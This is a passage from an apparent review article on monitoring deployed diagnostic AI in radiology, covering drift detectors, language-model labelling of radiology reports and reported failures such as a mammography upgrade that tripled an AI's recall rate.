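In an invented example, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 head scans. The warning system flags half of the bleeds the tool misses and 5% of its correct negative results. Radiologists correct every flagged miss, but they also wrongly diagnose a bleed after 3% of the false warnings.

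| | 30% of patients have a bleed | 2% of patients have a bleed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bleeds the tool misses | 300 | 20 |
| Misses with a warning, all corrected | 150 | 10 |
| Correct negatives with a warning | 333 | 466 |
| New errors after false warnings | 10 | 14 |

At 2% prevalence, warnings about negative results cause more errors than they correct, and radiologists look again at 47 healthy patients for each bleed they find. A hospital might still accept the extra errors, since a missed bleed may well be worse than a false alarm. Warnings about positive results are much more likely to be justified, because 490 of the tool's 670 positive results are wrong at the same prevalence.

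The system's own mistakes tended to involve very faint bleeds and features that look like blood, which radiologists also find difficult. Its warnings are therefore least dependable on the scans where a radiologist most needs a second opinion. Its performance also varied across sex, age and racial groups. A hospital needs labelled scans to train the five models for each new use.

Fang and colleagues say that the system can identify declining performance in real time, but they describe no test in which the tool's performance declined, so they have no detection delay to report. A hospital could average the agreement over each month and watch for a fall, but this would be a different use of the system and would need its own test. A fall could mean that the main tool had become worse, that the five models had, or that the patients had become harder to diagnose. If a new scanner misled all six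 models in the same way, agreement wouldn't fall.

### A simulated service at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested several signals together. "Federated" means each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. The authors include staff of Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform. They ran stored chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI tools. They introduced no deliberate change and had no independent diagnoses, so the study tests whether the service can run, but not whether its alarms are right.

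The service flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust as unusual, and most of them had a quality problem, typically poor positioning. The number flagged means little because the researchers had set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of their unusualness score, so the service was bound to flag a little under 10% of the images. They don't report how many of the unflagged X-rays had the same problems, so the number it missed is unknown.

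For each finding that the tools report, such as an enlarged aorta, the service kept a cumulative-sum chart of how often the tool reported it, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the tool would report the finding. Four signals appeared across the two tools, although neither vendor had updated its software. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study, so twenty charts would produce about one, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. The X-rays also came from a sample chosen to include enough patients of each age, sex and type, so a trend in the charts could reflect how the sample was chosen.

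The third signal was agreement between readers and the AI. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's output on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 70% to 83% in the fitted model, although no single reader's record crossed the control limits. Luis and colleagues suggest in their abstract that automation bias was growing, but acknowledge in the paper that they can't distinguish it from justified trust. The sessions also contained different X-rays, and the researchers did not control for difficulty. The fall in rejected clot flags in routine care could likewise reflect either automation bias or justified trust.

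The dashboard showed each result about 20 seconds after the image arrived, but this processing time doesn't show how quickly the service would detect a decline.

The platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers tried to collect the second trust's data after that period. They could therefore report the image and output signals for only one trust. A hospital with the same retention period would lose its evidence long before it finished investigating a slow decline.

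### What an alarm should lead to

A manufacturer that retrains a tool has to decide whether the new version is good enough. Meanwhile, hospitals are still using the old one, which may no longer be safe. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, a framework from Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, treat these as separate decisions. The main rules in their sepsis example were:

| Decision on the new version | Main condition |
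|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below a fixed reference |
| Conditional approval | Moderate data drift |
| Approve | Passes all the checks |

An independent alarm monitors the version already in use and sounds if that version performs badly on new patients or if the data have changed drastically. The framework can therefore approve the new version while raising an alarm about the old one, or reject the new version while the old one is failing. In the second case, the manufacturer has no safe version to offer, and someone has to decide quickly whether hospitals should stop using the tool.

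Afdideh and colleagues tested their decision rules on records from intensive care patients, retraining a simple sepsis model ten times. The early rounds used ordinary data from one hospital. For the later rounds, they arranged events to produce each kind of decision. For example, adding patients from a second hospital led to conditional approval, while a batch of 25,000 records with corrupted labels and measurements cut sensitivity to 43%, which led to rejection and an alarm. They say the test checks the decision rules but doesn't show how well the rules would detect unplanned drift.

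The framework sent a model with a sensitivity of 70.2% to clinical review because it was 2.1 points below the reference. In the next round, the full system, which includes the alarm, approved a model with a sensitivity of 69.7%, although the comparison with the reference alone would have sent that model to review as well. Replacing a failing model quickly makes some sense, but the check on the replacement should not be relaxed in an emergency.

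A more realistic test used unaltered data. The researchers took batches of patients from the original hospital and from the second one, and calculated a drift score from 34 features of each patient's record. They repeated this 100 times for each hospital and batch size. At the threshold for moderate drift, the score detected drift in none of the second hospital's batches of 100 patients or fewer, 11% of its batches of 200, and all of its batches of 500. The time to detection therefore depends on how quickly a unit admits patients. A unit that admits 50 such patients a month would need ten months to collect 500.

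The score raised no false alarms on 100 batches from the original hospital, a result compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. It never reached the higher level that triggers the alarm about the tool in use, even when every patient came from another hospital. The researchers don't give the sepsis model's accuracy on these batches, so the test shows that the score can detect different patients but not whether it can detect worse predictions.

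They also applied the framework to software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, using real differences between groups of patients. In this test, any drop in accuracy from one batch to the next triggered an alarm. One alarm came when the overlap between the software's outline and the experts' fell from 0.748 to 0.745. This rule would trigger an alarm about half the time even if the software's performance never changed.

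From the eighth round on, the framework rejected every new version for doing worse on the fixed test set than the last approved version, even though overlap on the incoming scans rose from 0.89 in round seven to 0.93 in round eleven. Whether those rejections were right depends on which patients the software will see next, which no one can determine from a fixed test set.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

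In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a drift alarm means that a tool has become less accurate. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur, noise and rotation, and compared detectors on samples of 200 images. A detector that monitored the model's internal summary of each image raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, while one that monitored the model's outputs raised an alarm for 52%. In 30 tests on unaltered images for each of two models, each detector raised one or two false alarms per model.

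The higher detection rate isn't necessarily an advantage. The researchers also tested harmless changes, altering the internal summary only in ways that the model's final step ignores, so every output stayed the same. The detector that monitored the summary raised an alarm all six times, and the one that monitored the outputs never did. Both worked correctly, but a hospital that investigated every alarm from the summary detector would spend time on changes that affected no patient.

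Monitoring the outputs did not provide a general measure of harm either. A shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to increases in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. But it was worse at predicting how far AUROC would fall than both a simple average of past changes and the internal summary.

AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a software update raised every score equally, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but more patients would cross the threshold for a flag. A hospital that monitored only AUROC could miss a large increase in false alarms.

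The two models in the main experiment had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. They disclosed this and kept the models. Two better models later showed the same separation between harmless changes and output changes, so poor model quality is unlikely to explain it. The study compared separate batches, so it did not measure detection delay.

These results help to sort the methods by what a hospital would have to supply and what it could expect in return.

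| Method | True diagnoses needed | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score of Soin and colleagues | To choose the weights | Wrong views, children's X-rays and other large changes | Harmful changes unlike those used to choose the weights |
| Image and output comparison of Kore and colleagues | None | A new disease, or a large change in the patients | Small changes, especially in small samples |
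| Chart of negative results, Prathapan and colleagues | None | A sudden change in how often the tool flags patients | Errors that leave the share of flags almost unchanged |
| Five-model agreement of Fang and colleagues | To train the five models | Single results that are probably wrong | Errors that all the models share |
| Reader agreement of Luis and colleagues | None | A change in how readers respond to the AI | Whether readers are right to agree |
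| Drift score and fixed test set of Afdideh and colleagues | None for the drift score, expert labels for the test set | Different patients, and worse retrained versions | Changes in how features vary together, and patients absent from the test set |
| Average output probability, Badea and colleagues | To learn how shifts relate to harm | Changes that make probabilities less accurate | The size of a loss in ranking accuracy |

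Signals that work without diagnoses cannot reliably detect concept drift, such as a change in the definition of a borderline clot, because the scans and the tool's outputs can stay the same. Soin and colleagues assumed that no such drift occurred, and Afdideh and colleagues left it for future work.

### From sudden changes to slow ones

A detector that catches imposed changes will probably also catch sudden faults of a similar size. Hospitals do send images of the wrong view or age group to a tool, and a detector that detects side views in a stored dataset should also detect them in live data. The mammography update tripled an AI's recall rate, and at 40 mammograms a day, a chart of the tool's outputs would probably reveal a change that large within days.

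These tests give much less reason to expect detectors to catch a slow decline, because none of the researchers report imposing one. Their changes came all at once or as separate batches, and the most realistic cases, the pandemic and the move to another hospital, were also abrupt.

Gradual change makes it hard to choose a reference period. Kore and colleagues compared each month with one about two months earlier. If the share of patients over 65 rose by half a percentage point a month, each comparison would involve a difference of about one point. Their detector needed a difference of 11 points with 4,000 X-rays, so it might never react, however long the trend lasted. With a fixed reference, such as the year before the tool arrived, the difference would build up and reach 11 points after nearly two years. But harmless differences from new equipment, new protocols and ordinary changes in the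 patients would build up too. After two years, a sensitive detector would quite likely raise an alarm whether or not accuracy had changed.

Stored data are also cleaner than the data a hospital produces each day. Kore and colleagues began with 527,887 images and kept fewer than half, excluding incomplete records and X-rays from all but the ten most common machines. This simplified the experiment but removed rare equipment, which is one source of drift. Soin and colleagues suspect that careful curation helps explain why their model stayed so accurate on unaltered data. False alarms would probably be more frequent on a live feed, where nobody has removed the difficult cases.

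A hospital could test a detector on its own archive before relying on it. To test a chart of the tool's outputs, staff could take two years of scans with reliable diagnoses and change the tool's answer from positive to negative on a slowly growing share of the real clots, until sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%. To test a detector that monitors images, they would have to degrade the images gradually instead. They should leave the awkward cases in, repeat the test with different starting dates, and count the false alarms on the unaltered archive. If the detector takes nine months to react, the hospital still needs expert audits more often than every nine months, even when the detector has raised no alarm.

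## What monitoring has found in deployed systems

Few hospitals have published what they found by monitoring diagnostic AI in daily use, whereas tests on stored data show only what a detector might catch. Sometimes scans stop reaching the tool, or its results stop coming back. The scans or the patients sometimes change too. The tool also sometimes gets more diagnoses wrong, which a hospital can confirm only with the true diagnoses.

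*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework at Stanford Health Care that monitors system integrity, performance and impact separately. System integrity covers downtime, software errors and the side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT. Performance covers accuracy as medical practice changes, and impact covers whether the tool still benefits anyone. Each monitoring plan names who must act when a measure changes and what they must do.

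### How a report becomes a label

Most programmes that measure accuracy compare the tool with radiologists' reports, and they increasingly use a language model to read the reports. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, describe such a system for a triage tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull:

1. The tool analyses a head scan and sends a short yes-or-no message, which a receiving program stores in a database.
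2. Once a day, a script fetches the radiologists' reports and extracts the "impression", the part that sums up the findings.
3. The script adds the impression to a fixed prompt with several worked examples. The prompt asks whether the text describes an acute bleed inside the skull and, if so, which type.
4. Eight language models each return "true" or "false" in a fixed format. Their randomness setting is zero, so that the same report should get the same answer each time. Four matching votes make a consensus.
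5. The label goes beside the tool's answer, and radiologists review the conflicts.

Radiologists who reread only the report in the last step can find out whether the language models misread it, but they have to open the scan to learn whether the tool or the original radiologist was right. The reviewers in Flanders and colleagues' study read only the reports, so their review tested the labels more than the tool.

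*Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment* (Maehara, 2025) describes a similar system for lung clots, with one small open model and a dashboard where staff can open individual cases. The American company Radiology Partners also uses language models this way, both before and after a tool goes live, as its director of clinical AI explains in *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* (Radiology Business).

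Language models are attractive for labelling cases because they are fast. *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, a blog post by deepc, which sells AI software to hospitals, compares language-model and human labelling of 100,000 cases from a brain-imaging tool that produced over a hundred findings per case. The language model took three days, while human reviewers had not finished after 64 days.

### What a small labelling error does

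Even a labeller that is right 98% of the time can badly distort the measured sensitivity of the tool. The clot tool from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose that the radiologists' reports are all correct, and that the language model labelling them recognises 98% of the reports that describe a clot and wrongly finds a clot in 2% of the others.

| 10,000 scans | 15% of patients have a clot | 5% of patients have a clot |
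|---|---:|---:|
| Clots labelled correctly | 1,470 | 490 |
| Clot-free reports labelled as clots | 170 | 190 |
| Labelled clots that the tool flagged | 1,331 | 450 |
| Measured sensitivity | 81% | 66% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 90% |

Nearly all the error comes from clot-free scans whose reports are wrongly labelled as showing a clot. The tool correctly leaves most of these scans unflagged, but each unflagged scan is then counted as a miss. The rarer the disease, the larger the share of positive labels that are wrong.

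Because the size of this distortion depends on prevalence, it can mislead even a hospital that only wants to know whether accuracy is changing. If the hospital in the left-hand column started scanning lower-risk patients and came to match the one in the right-hand column, its dashboard would show sensitivity falling by 15 points even though the tool had not changed. A new version of the language model or a new style of report could also produce a false decline. The hospital should keep the labeller's version fixed, recheck it periodically against a few hundred hand-read reports, and relabel old reports whenever it changes the model. A fixed field in the report, such as the pick list for pulmonary embolism described earlier, avoids most of the problem.

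### One brain-bleed tool, four measures of its accuracy

Flanders and colleagues ran their system on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, performed between July 2024 and April 2025. The tool, made by Viz.ai, flagged 4.9% of the scans. The researchers then calculated the tool's accuracy with four different labellers. The number of reports that each labelled as showing a bleed can be calculated from the published figures.

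| Labeller | Reports labelled as a bleed | Tool's measured sensitivity | Tool's measured positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight open models, four votes needed | about 2,400 | 46% | 74% |
| Nine models, five votes needed | about 2,100 | 50% | 71% |
| The three best models | about 1,700 | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o alone | about 1,700 | 51% | 59% |

The scans, reports and tool outputs are the same in every row. If a hospital switched from GPT-4o to the eight open models, the tool's measured positive predictive value would rise by 15 points.

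Two radiologists read 1,726 of the impressions, including every case where the eight-model consensus conflicted with the tool. They set aside 236 (14%) as ambiguous or incomplete, for example because the radiologist who wrote the impression had noted only that nothing had changed since the last scan. The error rates on the other 1,490 imply that the consensus labelled roughly 1,140 as bleeds, and that about 430 of those described no acute bleed inside the skull. A common error was to label scalp swelling or bruising as a bleed, because the prompt used the word "intracranial" without spelling out what that excludes.

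Replacing the labels on those reports with the reviewers' answers raises the tool's sensitivity from 46% to about 58%, and its positive predictive value from 74% to about 80%. So about a third of the tool's apparent misses were labeling errors by the language models. The rest might be real misses, ambiguous reports, or old bleeds that the tool is not meant to detect, and someone would have to check the scans to find out.

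Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than a single one, but their evidence is weak. They tested the labellers partly by how well each agreed with the triage tool, and a labeller can agree more closely with the tool without reading reports more accurately. Judged against human reviewers, the eight-model consensus was right on 65% of reports, compared with 79% and 78% for the best single models, the largest Llama model and GPT-4o. That comparison is unfair to the consensus, because the reviewers had picked out the reports where it disagreed with the tool, which is where its errors would be concentrated. Human review of a random sample of reports would have shown which approach was more reliable.

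The study gives one accuracy figure for the whole period, so it does not show whether accuracy drifted. The system also did not count the scans that the tool failed to analyse.

Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger study in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*. According to a summary by Flanders and colleagues, it included 332,809 head scans from 37 radiology practices. Of the studies covered here, it comes closest to a result from a multi-site registry such as Assess-AI. The tool flagged 13,569 scans (4%). Reviewers checked the images and reports for a random 200 of these and found one bleed that the language model had overlooked in a report and no ambiguous ones. The researchers had developed their prompt on real reports beforehand, which probably helped.

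Because these reviewers opened the scans whether or not the radiologist had agreed with the tool, they could find errors that both had made. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a trade summary of what appears to be the same study, mentions one case of automation bias. But the tool had flagged all 200 scans, so the review can't show how many bleeds the tool and the radiologists both missed.

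### An alarm for lung scans

In *Beyond FDA Clearance*, Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues (2024) used one language model to check two commercial tools at Emory University on scans from April to October 2023.

| | In the evidence for FDA clearance | At Emory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lung-clot tool, sensitivity | 93.0% | 80.3% |
| Lung-clot tool, specificity | 93.7% | 98.0% |
| Brain-bleed tool, sensitivity | 93.6% | 92.2% |
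| Brain-bleed tool, specificity | 92.3% | 90.3% |

The lung-clot tool missed about one reported clot in five, nearly three times the miss rate in the manufacturer's evidence. Labelling errors probably explain little of this, since the language model made no mistakes about clots in 500 hand-checked reports. Emory's patients may have had smaller clots than the patients in the original test, or the tool may have had a stricter threshold for flagging scans, which would also fit its higher specificity. Either way, this is a local shortfall rather than a decline, and the tool may have performed like this at Emory from the first day.

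A study of 11,999 lung scans performed between April 2023 and June 2024 also looked for change over time. Aidoc, which sells imaging AI, has published a summary of it. A language model classified the radiology reports, software compared them with the output of a commercial clot detector, and radiologists reviewed the conflicts. The reports and the detector disagreed on 373 scans (3.1%). In 111 of these, the detector had flagged a clot that the report did not mention, which leaves 262 in which the report described a clot that the detector had not flagged. If the 1,285 scans that the summary counts as positive are those with a clot in the report, the detector flagged about 80% of them, nearly the same as the Emory figure.

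The study defined drift as a discrepancy rate above the 95% confidence interval for seven days in a row. It must have calculated this rate from more than one day's scans. With about 26 scans a day, the study averaged fewer than one discrepancy a day, and a single day would need at least three to exceed the limit. Even if the discrepancy rate tripled, only about 44% of days would have that many, and seven such days in a row would take around a year and a half to occur. An average over the preceding days or weeks would detect such an increase much sooner. It would also make the seven-day requirement easier to meet than it sounds, because each day's average shares most of its scans with the previous day's.

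According to Aidoc, a 2–3% decline in the tool's specificity doubled or tripled the discrepancies, and the system could detect this within about three weeks. No other programme here comes as close to catching a loss of accuracy, but the summary doesn't specify whether specificity really fell in the hospital or the researchers simulated the fall. It also doesn't include a cause, a response or a false-alarm rate. The missing response may point to a simulation, since one would expect a report of so many extra false positives from a live tool to include what the hospital did about them.

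The method is better at detecting extra false alarms than extra misses. Because so few of the scans show clots, a three-point fall in specificity raises the discrepancy rate by 2.7 points, while a ten-point fall in sensitivity raises it by at most 1.1 points.

The study had a more definite result for individual patients. Of the 111 flags with no clot in the report, 29 triggered an alert because no radiologist had engaged with them, and four of those 29 scans (14%) did contain a clot. That rate is close to the result of the larger clot study in the trade magazine RT, which also tested an Aidoc tool. Expert chest radiologists adjudicated the disagreements in that study, and according to RT, the AI was right in 11.3% of them and the original radiologists in 88.7%. A hospital could check daily for ignored flags even if it never detects drift. But someone has to reopen the scan within hours to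 help the patient, and the study worked from past scans.

### Accuracy over months and years

Xi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm*, followed a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs from April 2022 to May 2025. They studied its use at a university hospital and a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The study included 30,348 scans, and 3,565 of the reports described a clot. The labels came from structured reports and from language software supplied by the tool's vendor.

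The researchers modeled sensitivity and specificity using the hospital, the scanner, the patient's characteristics and the year, then removed variables that did not improve the fit enough. They kept the year in the model for specificity but not in the one for sensitivity.

This is some of the best available evidence that a deployed diagnostic tool kept its sensitivity. With about 1,140 reported clots a year, a fall of five percentage points from one full year to another would probably have shown up, though a fall of two might not. The year could matter for specificity because there were about 8,600 clot-free scans a year, enough to reveal a change of about a third of a percentage point. Specificity was high overall, so the yearly differences may be real but too small to matter to patients.

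There are two reasons for caution. In 87% of cases, the tool's result was available before the radiologist began dictating, so the reports may share some of its misses. New equipment is also a leading suspected cause of drift, but the researchers excluded scans from the most obvious example, photon-counting CT scanners, which produce much finer images.

The study found that the tool's sensitivity was lower for outpatients at the safety-net hospital, younger patients, men with a low body mass index and non-Hispanic Black patients. Sensitivity was also lower overall than in earlier publications. Dapamede and colleagues also saw their lowest sensitivity in outpatients, but found no differences by race, age or sex. Xi and colleagues suggest that the tool may be reporting too few clots. They don't describe any change to the tool or to how the hospitals used it.

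Only one series, a short one, covers a disease other than lung clots. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC, which measures how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, stayed at about 0.70 over the 19 weeks after deployment. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period, but the review gives no margins of error, so the variation could be chance. Nineteen weeks is also too short to show much about slow decline, particularly in a tool that was mediocre to begin with.

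### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic published the fullest account of what a monitoring team does from week to week. Its 17 in-house algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total, and one that measures body composition accounts for nearly four-fifths of those runs. Most of the 17 outline organs or process images, so their record is only indirect evidence about diagnostic tools. However, diagnostic tools need much the same infrastructure to send each scan to the right algorithm and return a result.

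The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024. Before that, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing. Now software sends an alert when an algorithm crashes or uses too much memory. Each week, the team looks at control charts of how often each algorithm ran and how often radiologists pressed accept, rework or reject. The limits for these counts come from earlier calendar years. The limits for scanner settings and patient characteristics come from the data the team used to develop the algorithm. An alert goes out when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen before. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm with its users.

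Cook and colleagues report four problems that this system exposed.

Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain dropped to zero. Someone had changed the description attached to the MRI series, so the routing software no longer recognised the images. IT staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team corrected the routing rules.

Use of a prostate-outlining algorithm also fell to zero, this time after a change to the technical architecture. Its clinical sponsor pointed out that another model was already doing similar work, and the team retired the algorithm.

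The third signal was a surge in button presses for the body-composition algorithm. A new user who wanted the kidney-stone results had been responding to the body-composition results listed alongside them. This was a training problem, and the team revised its teaching materials. The mistake could still have affected patients, since accepted results can enter their records. It also shows that accept and reject counts can be a misleading measure of accuracy, because one confused user was enough to push the chart past its limit.

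The fourth problem took longest to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck repeatedly produced no output. Imaging specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each looked like a separate fault. The team did not see until the 2024 annual review that many came from the new photon-counting scanners. The failures were linked to the very large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce, not to the scanners themselves. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than half a millimetre, and started work on a new model.

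The monthly failure rate rose for much of 2024, while its running average stayed below 5%. Averaging over a long period can hide a recent change, so hospitals that chart a tool's discrepancy rate should plot the latest month beside the average.

Counting runs takes little effort and quickly shows when a frequently used algorithm has stopped running. The nerve-fibre algorithm normally runs about 29 times a week, so a week with no runs is very unlikely to be chance. But three of the 17 algorithms run only three or four times a week, and one that averages four will have a week with no runs about once a year by chance.

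The paper reports no decline in accuracy. The team can check three of the outlining algorithms for a decline, because it saves the specialists' corrected outlines and can calculate how far they overlap with the originals. Its annual reviews compare this overlap with scanner settings, but Cook and colleagues publish no overlap figures over time. Such figures would somewhat overstate the algorithms' accuracy, because a specialist who starts from the algorithm's outline will probably leave small errors alone.

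### Heart scans in Montreal

PACS-AI is an open-source platform that lets hospitals run imaging AI on their own computers. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the platform's first installations at six hospitals and gives usage figures from the Montreal Heart Institute. Three models there analyse coronary angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries).

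Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform sent the models 607 jobs, and 92 of them (15%) failed. All 92 failed because the platform had retrieved a study that contained no diagnostic angiogram, so it rejected the job before any model ran. The log includes a reason for each job that did not run, so a blank result can't be mistaken for a negative one.

Clinicians can also rate any result. Over 13 weeks they rated 638, or 14.9% of the reports that the models returned, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. A negative rating opens a short list of reasons:

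| Reason for a negative rating | Number |
|---|---:|
| Missed a relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong images or wrong side | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

At least 38 of the 140 complaints were about the text or the speed, not diagnostic accuracy. Approval improved over the 13 weeks, but Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating agreement rates as a measure of accuracy. Clinicians are more likely to review cases that look wrong, so the rate could rise because they reviewed different cases. The platform can trigger a re-examination of a model when approval falls below a set threshold, but the paper doesn't describe this happening.

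Two of the models have accuracy figures that don't depend on these ratings. One estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The researchers compared its estimates with ultrasound scans done within seven days in 207 patients, and its AUROC was 0.84 for detecting a fraction of 50% or less and 0.90 for 40% or less. The other model grades how well the right-hand pumping chamber contracts. Its AUROC was 0.83 when compared with ultrasound-based grades in 82 patients with a severe type of heart attack. The paper reports one such prospective evaluation for each model. Since many heart patients have an ultrasound anyway, a hospital could repeat the comparisons every year at little cost to see whether the models were getting worse.

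The platform's developers also found that the same model gave different results with different versions of PyTorch, the software library it runs on. They now send ten test scans with every model so each hospital can confirm that its installation gives the expected results. Ten scans are enough to reveal a broken installation but far too few to measure a change in accuracy.

### Counting what monitoring caught

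Sorted by the kind of fault, the confirmed detections are very uneven.

| Kind of fault | Confirmed cases | What happened | Response |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Broken pipeline | 3 | Two algorithms at Mayo stopped receiving scans; studies without a usable angiogram reached the queue in Montreal | Mayo repaired one route and retired the other model; none described in Montreal |
| Changed inputs | 1 | Large, thin-slice images from new scanners at Mayo made an algorithm fail | New routing limits, and a replacement model in development |
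| Diagnostic accuracy that fell over time | 0 | Two possible changes in specificity, in the studies by Aidoc and by Xi and colleagues | None described |

Mayo discovered the changed inputs because the algorithm crashed. If it had instead produced slightly worse outlines for the large images, the run counts and failure rates would have looked normal. The new-scanner alert might have prompted someone to check, but the count includes no case in which a hospital learned from an input alarm that a working tool had become less accurate.

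The zero in the last row is weaker evidence about the tools than it seems, because most of these programmes never followed accuracy over time. Emory and the brain-bleed studies each took one measurement, Mayo published none, and the PACS-AI paper reports one prospective evaluation for each of two heart models. That leaves the three-year clot study, the study of 11,999 scans and the COVID-19 tool. The two clot studies relied on the radiologists' reports, and neither describes having experts regularly check scans on which the report and the tool agreed.

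The problems found also tend to be those that take less work to detect. Counting how often a tool runs requires neither a diagnosis nor a doctor, and a fall to zero is obvious without statistics. Rohren's review of 200 flagged scans, by contrast, needed people to read both the images and the reports. Repeated every quarter, a review of that size would have a good chance of revealing a 12-point fall in a positive predictive value of 75%. To notice that the tool was missing more bleeds, the reviewers would also have to read thousands of unflagged scans, because so few of them contain bleeds.

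## Reported failures and how they were noticed

Some failures are known only from individual case reports. In one, the mammography upgrade described earlier tripled the share of women that a breast-screening AI would have recalled for further tests. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the AI was already in use at a screening service and flagged nearly 50% of studies until a new threshold corrected the problem. The original study, from the breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland, differs from this account in ways that matter for monitoring.

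### The upgrade that tripled a recall rate

Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI tool made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms of 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Human readers had already made all the decisions, so Mia did not influence anyone's care.

The tripling and the figure of nearly 50% are also separate findings. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall above a threshold. With the manufacturer's standard threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women screened over the three years. More than four-fifths of all the women screened had their mammograms before the upgrade. Even if Mia had recalled every woman screened after the upgrade, it would still have had to recall at least 36% of those screened before it to reach 47.7%. The standard threshold didn't suit this model of mammography machine, on which nobody had previously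 evaluated Mia.

Kheiron then calculated a new threshold from local data, and the effect of the mammography software upgrade became visible. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new.

The researchers noticed this in a chart of the AI's recall rate on each machine. The rate jumped on four machines at different times. They linked the jumps to the software upgrade using information stored with the images. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate hardly moved. The AI's recall rate is the share of women it flags, so it can be measured without diagnoses, but the researchers needed the upgrade dates and the human readings to interpret the jumps.

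The study used old images, so it gives no detection time. In live use, detection could have been quick. The busier machines handled roughly 100 women a week. If Mia normally recalled 11% of them, a control chart with limits at three standard deviations would signal at 21 recalls in a week. At a recall rate of 30%, nearly every week would reach that number.

Kheiron finally set separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade. On the 45,444 screens not used for calibration, these cut Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. Mia also flagged fewer of the 303 cancers that screening had found, 277 instead of 298. It would have recalled about 760 fewer women for each cancer it no longer flagged. The new recall rate was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. It was also above the British limit of 9%, which applies to the final decision after two readings and arbitration. The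 Royal College's guidance nevertheless describes the new rate as in line with clinical expectations.

The correction would have been harder in a live service. The data from after the upgrade included so few cancers that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 more to stabilise the threshold. At Grampian's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women, finding 35 takes some 4,300 screens, most of a year's work for one machine. In the meantime, a hospital could suspend the tool or raise the threshold until the flag rate returned to its old level. Raising the threshold is quick, but it assumes that cancers are no harder to tell from healthy tissue in the new images.

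At least one developer says it calibrates its tool to local cases before any clinical launch. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, it did this by choosing a threshold for each of two NHS screening centres from 10,000 local cases. Calibrating for each device can also help. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, separate thresholds for three devices cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. But if a hospital sets its thresholds only once, they may no longer be suitable after an upgrade.

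### A wrong threshold in a silent trial

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had a similar problem with new patients. They ran Google's mammography AI in silent mode at 12 London screening sites, with a threshold based on images from 2016. The trial took place in 2023. After about two weeks, they looked at the recall rates:

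| | AI at first | First human reader at first | AI after the threshold changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% |

The AI flagged two to three times as many women as the human reader did. It still ranked them as well as in earlier tests, with an AUROC of 0.98 both times, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the problem.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the high recall rates to differences between the 2016 and 2023 images. New equipment may have contributed. In their older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Tools from two companies therefore flagged unusually many women imaged on the same model.

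Missed cancers take much longer to count than recalls. In the retrospective part of the study, the AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found. That fell to 54.1% when the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months, some of which may not have been visible at screening. The silent trial included only 73 cancers, and the results varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues warn that drift would be hard to detect.

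### When the AI itself is updated

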